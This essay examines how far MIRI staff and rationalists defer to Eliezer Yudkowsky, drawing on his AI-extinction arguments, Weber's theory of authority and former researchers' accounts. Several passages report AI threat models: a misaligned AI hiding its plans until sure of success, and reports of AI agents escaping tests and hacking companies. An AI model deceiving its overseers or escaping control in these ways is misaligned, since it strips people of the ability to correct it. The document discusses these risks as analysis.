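# Deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI and in the rationalist community

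## Yudkowsky, MIRI and the rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for about two decades that AI smarter than humans could kill everyone. He founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, and started LessWrong, the internet forum around which the rationalist community formed. Since about 2022, people in and around these groups have argued publicly over how far they should trust his judgement of the danger. They usually call such trust deference, which means adopting another person's view, or moving towards it, because that person holds it.

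### The institute and the forum

Yudkowsky grew up in a Modern Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago. He left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems, never attended high school or college, and taught himself from then on. In 2000, with money from the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI) to make advanced AI arrive sooner, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI works for today. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) writes that, as he understands the history, much of the motive was fear of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to wipe out humanity by default, and thought that only a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could prevent this, if it came first.

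Within a few years he had come to see AI itself as the threat. From 2005 the institute worked in Silicon Valley on identifying and managing the risks of superintelligent machines, which most AI scientists then ignored. Yudkowsky called the goal "friendly AI", meaning a system designed from the start to want not to harm people, and to keep that desire as it learns and changes. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

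The institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. It sold the conference and its own name in December 2012 and became MIRI the following month. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and a further $7.7 million in 2020. In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication. Malo Bourgon is now its chief executive, Nate Soares its president and Yudkowsky a research fellow.

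Besides his work at the institute, Yudkowsky built a readership for his writing on how to think. Between 2006 and 2009 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on the blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he started LessWrong as an offshoot. His essays from the two sites, known as the Sequences, cover how human reasoning goes wrong and how people should revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, using probability theory as the standard. MIRI published more than 300 of them as an e-book in 2015. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that uses Rowling's plot to teach ideas from science and the study of reasoning.

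"Rationalist" here means a member of the community that these writings attracted, which is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. The word has nothing to do with the rationalism of Descartes. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the community, credits the Sequences with drawing it together but describes Yudkowsky as consistently distant from the work of organising it. Another organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong today.

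The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank AI among the largest dangers facing humanity, and MIRI long aligned itself with the movement's aims. The audience for Yudkowsky's opinions on AI therefore includes many people who choose jobs and donations partly based on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

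### What he thinks will happen

Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. MIRI takes the same position as an institution. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building such a system with the field's current understanding, and argues for this through a chain of claims. When Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) posted *The Problem* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Soares were both listed as authors.

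The argument begins with the claim that AI progress has no natural stopping point at the human level. MIRI cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player, and notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The second claim is that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, since finishing long and difficult tasks requires a system to keep steering towards a result. The third is that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. Engineers adjust billions of numerical parameters until a modern AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and nobody can yet tell from the parameters what those goals are. The fourth claim is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because humans would be in its way and could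 not stop it. The last is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this.

A reader who rejects any one of the first four claims can reject the conclusion. Most of the technical disagreement is about the third, specifically how far off an AI's goals would be and whether ordinary engineering would catch the error in time. The final claim matters more for how people quote Yudkowsky. He thinks doom is close to certain *if such an AI is built*, and he campaigns to prevent that.

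A few texts made these views widely known. In late 2021 MIRI published transcripts of long written discussions between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Richard Ngo. In comments on one exchange, Yudkowsky described how he expected a dangerous AI to behave: it might plot visibly at first, then learn to hide its plans, then wait until it was almost sure of success, so that people would notice nothing until they died. On 1 April 2022 he published the post usually called "Death with Dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and it alarmed many readers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its opening, "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". Yudkowsky proposed that people work to improve humanity's odds of survival anyway, and measure their success on a scale where each doubling of the odds counts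 equally, however small the odds were at the start.

"AGI Ruin", from June 2022, lists more than forty reasons why Yudkowsky expects alignment to fail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can do. The most important reason is that researchers have to succeed on their first attempt with a system powerful enough to kill them, whereas scientists can normally fail and try again. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike.

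Yudkowsky's book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was published in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reports their argument that AI companies are building software they do not understand, by methods closer to alchemy than to science. One sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the title's claim only probably true and wanted the word "probably" added to it. Opponents treated the book as the main text to rebut. In an essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, critics at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument they could answer. They wrote that it does have "a central figure", and named Yudkowsky.

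Yudkowsky and MIRI have continued the public campaign through 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed a year in which AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and hacked other companies. They also gave away 1,000 e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. Its website, *Do not accept*, is a mock list of terms and conditions that the public has supposedly agreed to, the first of which is that AIs are already escaping their makers' control. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) reported that the campaign includes a film intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. rcc welcomed the effort but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject, since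 it asserts the danger without explaining it.

### Credence, calibration and deference

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The one people in these circles most often ask each other about is p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is extremely high. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), Kevin Roose of The New York Times recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing Roose at 99.5 percent.

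Other people who work on AI risk give figures well below that. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two from this year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives "maybe 20%" for the next twelve months, but for a much broader set of outcomes that includes enslavement, major wars and the release of bioweapons.

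These numbers aren't directly comparable. They cover different events over different periods, and only some are conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Someone who accepts every argument in Yudkowsky's book could therefore still report a low p(doom) if they expect governments to ban the technology. But Hubinger and Yudkowsky also seem to disagree about the risk itself, since differences of definition probably don't explain the whole gap between 10% and 99.5%.

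Forecasters' standard test for probabilities is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If someone says "70%" on a hundred occasions, about seventy of those events should happen. If only fifty do, the person is overconfident. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, but human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would survive to check the forecast. People who want to know how seriously to take Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent therefore look at his earlier predictions about other things, which is why his track record takes up so much of the debate.

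The debate also relies on a distinction between inside views and all-things-considered views. A person's inside view is what they conclude from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. Their all-things-considered view also counts other people's opinions as evidence. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying that if he were advising governments he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next twenty years at 10%, and elsewhere that he "actually" thinks the existential risk is above 50%. A natural reading is that the higher number is Hinton's inside view and the lower one accounts for the views of colleagues who disagree, though the quotations don't settle this.

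Suppose a newcomer reads the main arguments and arrives at an inside view of 10%. She knows of two people who have studied the question for years, one of whom says 5% and the other 95%. If she averages the three opinions equally, her all-things-considered view is about 37%. If she disregards the second expert, it falls to 7.5%. If she gives the second expert half of the total weight and splits the rest equally between herself and the first, it rises to about 51%. She has learned nothing new about AI in any of these cases, so the differences come entirely from the weights. Under other methods of combining opinions too, when one adviser is far from everyone else, the result depends mostly on how much weight that adviser gets.

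She can also put too much weight on one person without meaning to. Suppose she finds a third expert, who also says 95%, and counts all four opinions equally. She gets 51% again. That is reasonable if the third expert reached the number independently, but if it came from the second expert, she has counted one opinion twice. In a deference cascade, people copy others who were themselves copying, so their agreement looks better supported than it is.

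Deference can still be reasonable. Hardly anyone has checked the evidence behind the medicines they take, and a person who insisted on doing so would be worse off. Garfinkel writes that most people lean towards the views of those they respect when they form a view on AI risk, and that this is reasonable, especially for someone who knows little about AI or has not spent long on the arguments. If someone you respect has studied the danger for years and thinks it is very high, their view is evidence. Many rationalists, however, distrust the experts most people would turn to. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," the AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan.

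Garfinkel argues that people who are unsure how great the risk from AI is should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He grants that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and that Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone to develop and spread the concern. But he fears that too much deference, especially among new members of the community, leads people to neglect other risks, makes them anxious and alienated, and gives the whole field a reputation for being irrational or cultish. He does not ask anyone to stop reading Yudkowsky, and he thinks misaligned AI may well deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival. He objects only to inferring that we are probably doomed from the fact that Yudkowsky believes we are.

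## What kind of authority he has

Unlike patients who trust a licensed doctor, people who take Yudkowsky's word about AI can't rely on formal credentials, because he has none. Critics often attribute his influence to charisma, and some call the rationalists his cult. Sociologists define "charisma" fairly exactly, so it is possible to check, at least roughly, whether the word fits. The answer affects how easily anyone could correct the deference. People who trust Yudkowsky's judgement can trust it less after a failed forecast, but people who believe what their friends believe may never look at his forecasts.

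### Weber's three types

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, classified authority by why people accept it as legitimate. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief because he holds his position by a custom they regard as sacred. Under legal authority (often called legal-rational), they obey an official because a system of rules gives that office the right to issue certain orders. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they trust in that person's exceptional holiness, heroism or character. Weber did not expect real cases to match any of these types exactly.

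Weber's legal type of authority is the familiar kind found in bureaucracies. Each post has defined duties, lower posts answer to higher ones, officials qualify through training, and nobody owns their post. Charismatic leaders do without all of this. They choose disciples for their personal gifts, pay them no salary, and live on donations or plunder. They don't have to follow precedent either. Weber compares them to Jesus, who told his listeners what was written and then told them something different.

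For Weber, a charismatic leader need not have unusual gifts, because he cared only about how followers see the leader. His examples include prophets, war heroes and the Mormon founder Joseph Smith, who he thought might have been a swindler. Calling Yudkowsky charismatic in this sense describes how his readers see him and leaves open whether he is right about AI.

Followers first trust a charismatic leader because of some sign or proof, originally a miracle, and they come to see recognising him as a duty. If he goes a long time without success, and above all if he brings his followers no benefit, his authority will probably disappear. Chinese emperors, for example, had to do public penance after droughts and floods, and sometimes had to abdicate. Because charisma is fragile, groups tend to convert it into something more ordinary, a process called routinisation. The leader's charisma may pass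 to a successor, as with the Dalai Lamas, or attach to an office, so that people respect whoever holds the post.

Weber defines authority as the likelihood that people will obey someone's commands. He excludes influence that comes only from being better at something, such as discussion. He admits that the line is blurry, and that a salon can come close to domination without being a system of authority. The closest modern equivalent of a salon is probably a popular blog with a busy comment section. If a reader of the Sequences changes her mind because an argument convinces her, authority has played no part. For beliefs, the closest thing to obedience is accepting a claim because of who made it, regardless of the argument.

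### Trust, expectation and formal power

Effective altruists who write about deference usually distinguish two reasons for it. Epistemic deference means adopting someone's view because you think they are in a better position to know. Deference to authority means going along with someone's view because you are expected to under a formal or social arrangement. A programmer who builds software to the lead designer's plan while privately preferring another is deferring to authority. This is often sensible, since large projects could hardly run otherwise.

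But people confuse the two. An employee may adopt her boss's opinion as a working assumption and find a year later that she believes it. A newcomer may take up a famous thinker's view because it makes her welcome, and tell herself that she holds it because he knows more than she does. He probably does know more, so neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether she holds the view for that reason or because it makes her welcome.

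Unlike both of these, formal power lets someone who controls jobs, grants or a forum get people to comply even if they think he is a fool. Yudkowsky seems to have less of it than outsiders assume. Other people have long managed MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director until 2015, Soares succeeded him, and Bourgon took over in 2023. Yudkowsky's title of research fellow gives him no power over staff. He doesn't run LessWrong either, and large funders make their own decisions.

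A founder can keep a great deal of informal power at an organisation that pays people's salaries. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), a researcher whom MIRI had once paid, regretted how far he and others deferred to Yudkowsky. In the comments that year, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what had caused this, and suggested youth, human nature, or being paid by an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded and strongly influenced. Benson-Tilsen replied that he took being paid as "more obligation to not defer". His reply is weak evidence, because it is one person's report of his own motives, and people are not very good at noticing when a salary affects their opinions.

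Benson-Tilsen did accept the suggestion about human nature, writing that people want to defer partly because it keeps them in step with their tribe about what matters and how to act. This motive is much closer to social expectation than to trust in expertise. It also suggests that the group can create pressure to defer even if the founder exerts none.

In 2016, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, gave some reason to think that rationalists are not under very strong pressure to agree with Yudkowsky. In *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*, he reported that he could not find anything rationalists had to believe. Plenty of them, he wrote, did not expect AI to transform the world soon, and plenty had reservations about the probability theory that Yudkowsky recommends. If the group requires no particular belief, people can stay in it without accepting Yudkowsky's.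 But Alexander was describing a large, loose social scene. A smaller circle whose members work on AI risk full-time could expect much more agreement, and his essay gives no evidence about that.

### Signs of charisma

The essay also contains the most quoted joke about Yudkowsky's authority. After several paragraphs of failing to define rationalism, Alexander declares that it is the belief that Yudkowsky is "the rightful caliph", then immediately takes it back with "No! Sorry!" The joke refers back to the opening of *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*, about the split between Sunni and Shia Muslims over who should have succeeded Muhammad. Alexander argues that such disputes don't explain much about the groups today. In his account, people who already resemble each other gather around a "rallying flag", develop their own culture, and stay together long after the flag has stopped mattering. The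 rationalists' flag was the Sequences. Liking Yudkowsky's blog was a good proxy for many other traits, so his readers got along and started to meet.

In context, Alexander was arguing that the community is not really about Yudkowsky. The blogger Zack Davis later repeated the line, without the retraction, as Alexander's description of rationalism. Because the joke needs some truth to be funny, it is weak evidence that readers saw Yudkowsky as the central figure, but it is not evidence that they did what he told them.

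There is better evidence of unusual devotion in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where Garfinkel reports that he has "even encountered the idea" that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person who can think clearly about alignment risk. This is close to Weber's definition, because it credits one man with a power that ordinary people lack. Garfinkel mentions the idea in a footnote and doesn't say how many people hold it. He also thinks that some people dismiss Yudkowsky too readily because he lacks credentials, which amounts to judging him by bureaucratic standards.

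In the discussion under the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, listed real decisions for which it matters whose probabilities you trust. One was whether there should be an organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, and how large its budget should be. Shah was not proposing one, but he expected readers to take the question seriously, and few researchers in any field have colleagues who would discuss their health that way. An admirer could argue that Yudkowsky's stamina is a sensible thing to spend money on because his ideas are worth far more than anyone else's, but that defence depends heavily on whether they are.

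Garfinkel's main evidence is the reaction to "Death with Dignity". In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he points out that the post contained no substantial arguments, and says he can't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as large an impact. He takes this as a testament to "the power of deference". That seems right but incomplete, because the post could also have alarmed a reader who had no devotion to Yudkowsky. If the person who has worked longest on a problem announces that he has given up, that is news, as it would be if a company's founder sold all his shares. The episode doesn't show whether readers changed their views by a reasonable amount.

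Even people who think Yudkowsky overconfident can trust him deeply on particular subjects. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo found that to work out how much to defer to Yudkowsky, he needed a theory of how agents with different outlooks should cooperate. He said Yudkowsky was probably the person whose thoughts on that theory he trusted most, so "I guess we should meta-defer to him". Ngo was joking, but he meant the compliment. He based it on the quality of Yudkowsky's thinking on a specific question, whereas the followers Weber describes believe in the whole person.

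In *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, Davis recalls having said that Yudkowsky "taught me everything I know" and had "rewritten my personality over the internet". In November 2018 Yudkowsky argued on Twitter that people who ask for a different pronoun are not lying, and that nobody defends truth by insisting on one particular meaning for a disputed word. Davis thought this contradicted the Sequences, which include a long series of essays on the ways a definition can be wrong. He and some allies spent almost two years trying to get Yudkowsky to clarify his position, and eventually he did. Davis persisted that long because he had believed in Yudkowsky, and he came away regarding the community as a fake.

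So far this looks like Weber's account of a leader whose powers fail, but Davis treated the Sequences as binding on their author. He quoted Yudkowsky's old essays against him, passage after passage, and demanded that he live up to them. A purely charismatic leader can overrule what he said before, and his disciples will accept the new teaching because it comes from him. Treating the texts as binding is nearer to traditional authority, under which custom limits the chief as well as his subjects.

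### Signs against it

Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups around the edges of the community, and several said that the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult. But Brennan does not think Yudkowsky wants to run one. He keeps his distance from community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages his readers from isolating themselves, and rarely tells his fans to do anything.

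If authority is the likelihood that people obey commands, Yudkowsky has little opportunity to exercise it, because he issues hardly any. Brennan's article also describes a leader who did have this kind of authority, Brent Dill, who led a camp at the Burning Man festival called Black Lotus. Its members believed that Dill understood their shared system of ideas better than anyone, and this gave him a lot of control over them. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill would consult several of the others. If three said he was in the wrong and one took his side, he sent that one to talk to the objector. Brennan reports nothing like this about Yudkowsky, but Brennan is a rationalist and was investigating other groups, so the article is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's conduct.

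Brennan thinks that many people arrive wanting an authority. The Sequences imply that there is an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can become brilliant and successful and join the small elite that will shape humanity's future. Readers who believe this hope that somebody trustworthy will change how they think and then give them a part in the plan. They are disappointed to find a community of ordinary people muddling through.

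Since charisma depends on what followers believe, they can confer it on a man who does not want it. His reluctance to lead is good evidence that he doesn't exploit his followers' devotion, but much weaker evidence that they aren't devoted to him. According to Brennan, rationalists may be especially prone to this devotion because someone who concludes that society is badly wrong, and realises that she can't do better on her own, is likely to look for a person who can. Her distrust of conventional experts then makes her more vulnerable to a charismatic leader, because she no longer listens to the people who could have corrected him.

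Yudkowsky's career since 2022 is also hard to reconcile with Weber's idea that charisma needs success. By that account, his admission of defeat in "Death with Dignity" should have cost him his following, yet three years later he had a bestseller. Perhaps his readers never saw him as charismatic and were instead impressed by his arguments or his foresight. Alternatively, prophets of doom may differ from other prophets because worse news makes them look more right. The second explanation is a bit too convenient, because it would let almost any outcome count as proof.

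Other people and organisations have taken over much of what Yudkowsky used to do. Managers run the institute and the forum, and according to *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, Alexander became the community's leading writer after Yudkowsky stopped writing full-time. This resembles routinisation, but in full routinisation the reverence also passes to whoever takes over the work. People still argue about deference to Yudkowsky by name, but nobody seems to write essays about excessive deference to MIRI's chief executive.

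How far this applies to rationalists in general is a separate question, and Alexander had already complained about critics who conflate Yudkowsky with the community. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, he answered a long article by Topher Hallquist that accused LessWrong of "crackpot tendencies" and supported this mainly with a list of Yudkowsky's beliefs. Alexander conceded that this was partly fair, since Yudkowsky founded the community and his writings are extremely influential, but pointed out that Margaret Sanger's support for eugenics is a poor criticism of Planned Parenthood today. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Sanger died in 1966, while Yudkowsky can still change what people in his community believe by publishing a post.

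### Whether he invites deference

Yudkowsky wrote about these dangers early on, in several Sequences essays about cults from late 2007. One describes a "happy death spiral", in which liking a big idea makes you readier to believe the next good thing you hear about it, which makes you like it more, until the idea seems to explain everything and criticism of it seems wicked. Another, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", argues that groups slide in this direction by default and that members have to keep working against it. (Alexander, in *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*, prefers the word "tribe" to "cult".) A third is about the novelist Ayn Rand, whose admirers praised reason and independence while treating her as the last word on both. Yudkowsky's lesson was that thinkers should expect their successors to surpass them.

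In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky warns that nobody becomes a serious alignment researcher by reading his list and agreeing with it. His test is whether a person could have written such a list from scratch, without prompting. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thinks Yudkowsky opposes deference because he would become a bottleneck if everyone deferred to him. The field would then notice problems only as fast as he did, and would miss any that he missed.

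The same passage can be read less kindly, because Yudkowsky also complains in it that, after two decades, he is still the only person producing lists like this one. So the belief that worried Garfinkel, that only Yudkowsky thinks clearly about alignment, did not come purely from his fans. The test also gives ambitious newcomers a reason to present Yudkowsky's conclusions as their own, since he prizes people who reach them independently. This would make their deference harder to detect without reducing it.

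Dai holds Yudkowsky responsible for much of the over-deference to him. In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had encouraged it by "writing/talking in a highly confident style" and had not explicitly pushed back against it. He included this in a longer list of what he considers Yudkowsky's strategic errors. Garfinkel, who does not defend Yudkowsky's judgement, says almost the opposite in a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He writes that Yudkowsky isn't asking anyone to defer, has spent a huge amount of time laying out his reasoning so that people can judge it for themselves, and has often expressed concern about excessive deference.

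Both could be right. The cult essays are general warnings, and a reader can fully agree with them while assuming they apply to other people's gurus. Dai seems to have something more specific in mind, such as Yudkowsky telling people who had adopted his strategy on trust to work it out again for themselves. "AGI Ruin" comes closest to this, but it appeared in 2022, after people had been building careers on his ideas for years.

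The point about style is stronger. A writer who says he is 99.5 percent sure, and that most people who disagree haven't understood the problem, makes independent thought feel like a waste of time, whatever he says elsewhere about its value. Ngo partly defends Yudkowsky by suggesting that he may always state his inside view, while most other experts state their all-things-considered view. If so, he would sound more confident than they do even if his reasoning were no less careful. But readers who don't know about the difference will still defer to him too much.

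A Facebook post Yudkowsky wrote in February 2021 fits badly with the essays on cults. After a critic published a private email of Alexander's, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who openly hated the community, or him personally, was probably a bad person with no ethics. He was writing about hatred, not disagreement, and the critic had just violated a friend's privacy. But the leaders Weber describes treat people who refuse to recognise them as failing in a duty, and a member considering whether to criticise Yudkowsky publicly could easily have taken the post as a similar judgment on critics.

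Benson-Tilsen was willing to accept criticism of the style, but he thought many people were at fault for the deference. He says that between roughly 2016 and 2019 he told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer and to become experts on the key questions themselves. So some people near Yudkowsky did explicitly discourage deference, even if he didn't, but by Benson-Tilsen's account too much of it continued. Dai's history also counts somewhat against his own charge. He says that Yudkowsky's mistakes seemed obvious to him at the time and that he wrote posts and comments arguing against them, so reading the same confident style didn't stop him from disagreeing.

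## How his views reached MIRI staff and rationalists

In the decade before 2022, effective altruists' views on AI moved much closer to Yudkowsky's. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo called this shift more compelling evidence about Yudkowsky than any of the mistakes Garfinkel listed. Whether Ngo is right depends on why effective altruists changed their views. Each person who examined Yudkowsky's arguments and found them sound provides a check, however rough, on his reasoning, but people who simply followed him add little evidence.

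### Five routes

The most respectable way for a founder's view to spread is by argument. Someone reads the case that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goals, looks for a flaw, doesn't find one and changes her mind, as she would have done if the text had been anonymous.

She may instead trust Yudkowsky because she can't follow every step and he was right about things she could check. A former professional physicist in the same discussion, for example, came to respect Yudkowsky "quite a bit" more because his conclusions about physics kept matching the physicist's own, even on topics where experts disagree. That kind of trust is based on evidence, although the evidence is about physics.

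Selection can leave an institute with staff who agree with its founder even if none of them changed their minds or deferred to him. An institute that warns of an AI catastrophe attracts applicants who already expect one, and people who stop expecting it tend to leave.

A researcher whose salary, friends and reputation all come from one small community has a lot to lose by disagreeing. She may keep her doubts to herself, or gradually stop having them.

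A founder can also influence which questions people work on without influencing their answers. If he thinks the problem is mathematical, his followers will spend years on mathematics and may never form a serious opinion about, say, whether a treaty could work.

These routes should leave somewhat different traces:

| Route | What you would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Argument | People drop the view when someone finds a flaw in the case for it, and the same case persuades them when somebody else makes it |
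| Trust in the founder | Beliefs follow his announcements even when he gives no new reasons, and weaken when his forecasts fail |
| Selection | Staff held the view before they arrived, and those who lose it leave |
| Employment or status | People express more doubt anonymously, or after they have left |
| Control over questions | People who reject his answers still work on the problems he chose |

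The best evidence of how Yudkowsky's views reached MIRI's staff would be a record of what they believed before, during and after their time there, but nobody seems to have collected one. Most of the available evidence is testimony, and people are often wrong about why they believe things. One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post by Sam Clarke, described how this happens. Somebody tells you that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons. You think the reasons persuaded you, when you actually used them as an excuse to defer to the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done something like this "loads".

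### What former MIRI researchers say

In 2016 Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose between actions. It was one of Yudkowsky's main research interests. If somebody asked Benson-Tilsen why he worked on it, he would say that understanding it better would show what kinds of agent are possible, and eventually how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* he wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that" and added that the subject seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics.

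He still considers the long explanation true and useful. He could have defended decision theory well in a debate, but the arguments he would have used were not his main reason for choosing it. An outsider who asked him to justify his work would have heard a good answer and wrongly concluded that he chose the work because of those arguments. Someone can understand a view well enough to reconstruct the case for it and still have come to hold it for other reasons.

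Benson-Tilsen's account is credible partly because it is embarrassing to him. But he wrote it about nine years later, in an essay arguing that people should admit when they are deferring, so he had some reason to present a clear-cut example. The account is also more about what he worked on than what he believed, so it is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced a capable researcher's choice of questions, but weaker evidence that he influenced how likely that researcher thought doom was. Benson-Tilsen thinks this choice of questions did real damage, because many people deferred in the same way and the field neglected political solutions.

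Dai objected that anyone planning a whole career in AI safety could have become an expert on the strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question was very difficult, that mastering even one would take a career, and that he had been "just a kid" when he started. Dai wasn't satisfied, since Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his strategic thinking. But most people who enter a field young take its list of important problems from someone older, and it's hard to see how they could do otherwise. AI safety was unusual at that time because it had so few older people to take the list from.

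Benson-Tilsen told Dai that being paid made him feel obliged not to defer. Even if that's true, an employer can affect someone's work without changing their opinions, by paying for one kind of research and not another.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described more pressure in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). Her account begins with her decision to turn down a better-paid job at Google for MIRI, partly for the chance to work with people who took the Sequences seriously. She had already reached many of the ideas in the Sequences by herself, including a minority position on a well-known puzzle in decision theory, so she agreed with Yudkowsky on those subjects before he could have influenced her.

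In hindsight she also suspected that MIRI selected for "having little mental resistance to organizational narratives", since everything she knew about getting hired pointed towards it. If so, the selection was imperfect, because she later disagreed with her colleagues about how soon AGI would arrive and how secretive researchers should be. She recalls that people tried hard to change her mind. Someone in the community told her that if she thought AGI was not coming soon, she must believe she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality" (roughly, reasoning about how to reason).

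That remark is the clearest example in Taylor's account of someone demanding deference to Yudkowsky, and it is a bad argument. A person can disagree with a better thinker about one question because they have better information about it, or because even the best thinkers are sometimes wrong. Taylor doesn't say that the speaker worked at MIRI. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would "aggressively disagree" with this reasoning.

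Taylor also recalled Anna Salamon complaining that Michael Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Salamon ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) at the time, a nonprofit close to MIRI that taught workshops on reasoning. Vassar, a former head of MIRI, had been criticising the leaders' thinking and strategy. Taylor understood the worry to be that people who didn't agree on a leader would have trouble getting themselves to act. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar's criticism lowered people's opinions and never raised them.

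If Taylor understood Salamon correctly, Salamon, a senior figure near MIRI, was defending deference to Yudkowsky because it helped people coordinate, whether or not he was right. By Salamon's account, she was reasonably objecting to one-sided criticism. Two people's memories of an old conversation aren't enough to show which account is correct.

Taylor also describes rules that would have made independent judgement harder. MIRI became very secretive and told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, but to talk to an executive who could connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, arguing that open discussion of the subject among rationalists could speed up its development. Secrecy may have been justified if the research was dangerous. But staff who can't see each other's results have to rely more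 on the leaders' opinion of how the work is going, and people can't check their own forecasts against ones that aren't published.

She kept quiet for years after leaving, largely because she feared the reaction. This fits the idea that status and employment suppress disagreement, though it is evidence about what people said in public more than about what they believed. So outsiders in 2017 would have seen more agreement around MIRI than there was.

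Several people disputed Taylor's account. A psychiatrist who replied under the post attributed much of it to Vassar, with whom Taylor was collaborating at the time. The psychiatrist said Vassar was telling people that MIRI and CFAR were corrupt, but admitted to lacking hard evidence for every point. Taylor wrote that she had been seriously confused at the time about whether she or the leadership was wrong. She also says she did some of her best research at MIRI and calls Yudkowsky a philosopher of historic importance, though below Kant, Turing and Einstein.

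### Whether agreement inside MIRI is independent

One commenter responding to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* thought the debate focused too much on one man. The commenter argued that Nate Soares should count as a second opinion, since he had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky, seemed no less capable, and had reached a similar picture of the danger with roughly the same p(doom). Another commenter replied that this added little, because nobody was likely to become director of MIRI without agreeing, although there was plenty of disagreement at other levels of the institute.

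The first commenter replied that Soares's job was irrelevant because he was one of the most insightful researchers in the field. This is a fair defence of Soares, but it doesn't address selection. Suppose a hundred able people study Yudkowsky's case carefully and ten end up agreeing with it. MIRI would naturally hire from those ten. An outsider looking at MIRI would then find ten intelligent people who had all thought hard and reached the same conclusion, and would not see the other ninety. Even if all ten had reasoned independently and honestly, their agreement would exaggerate how convincing the case is.

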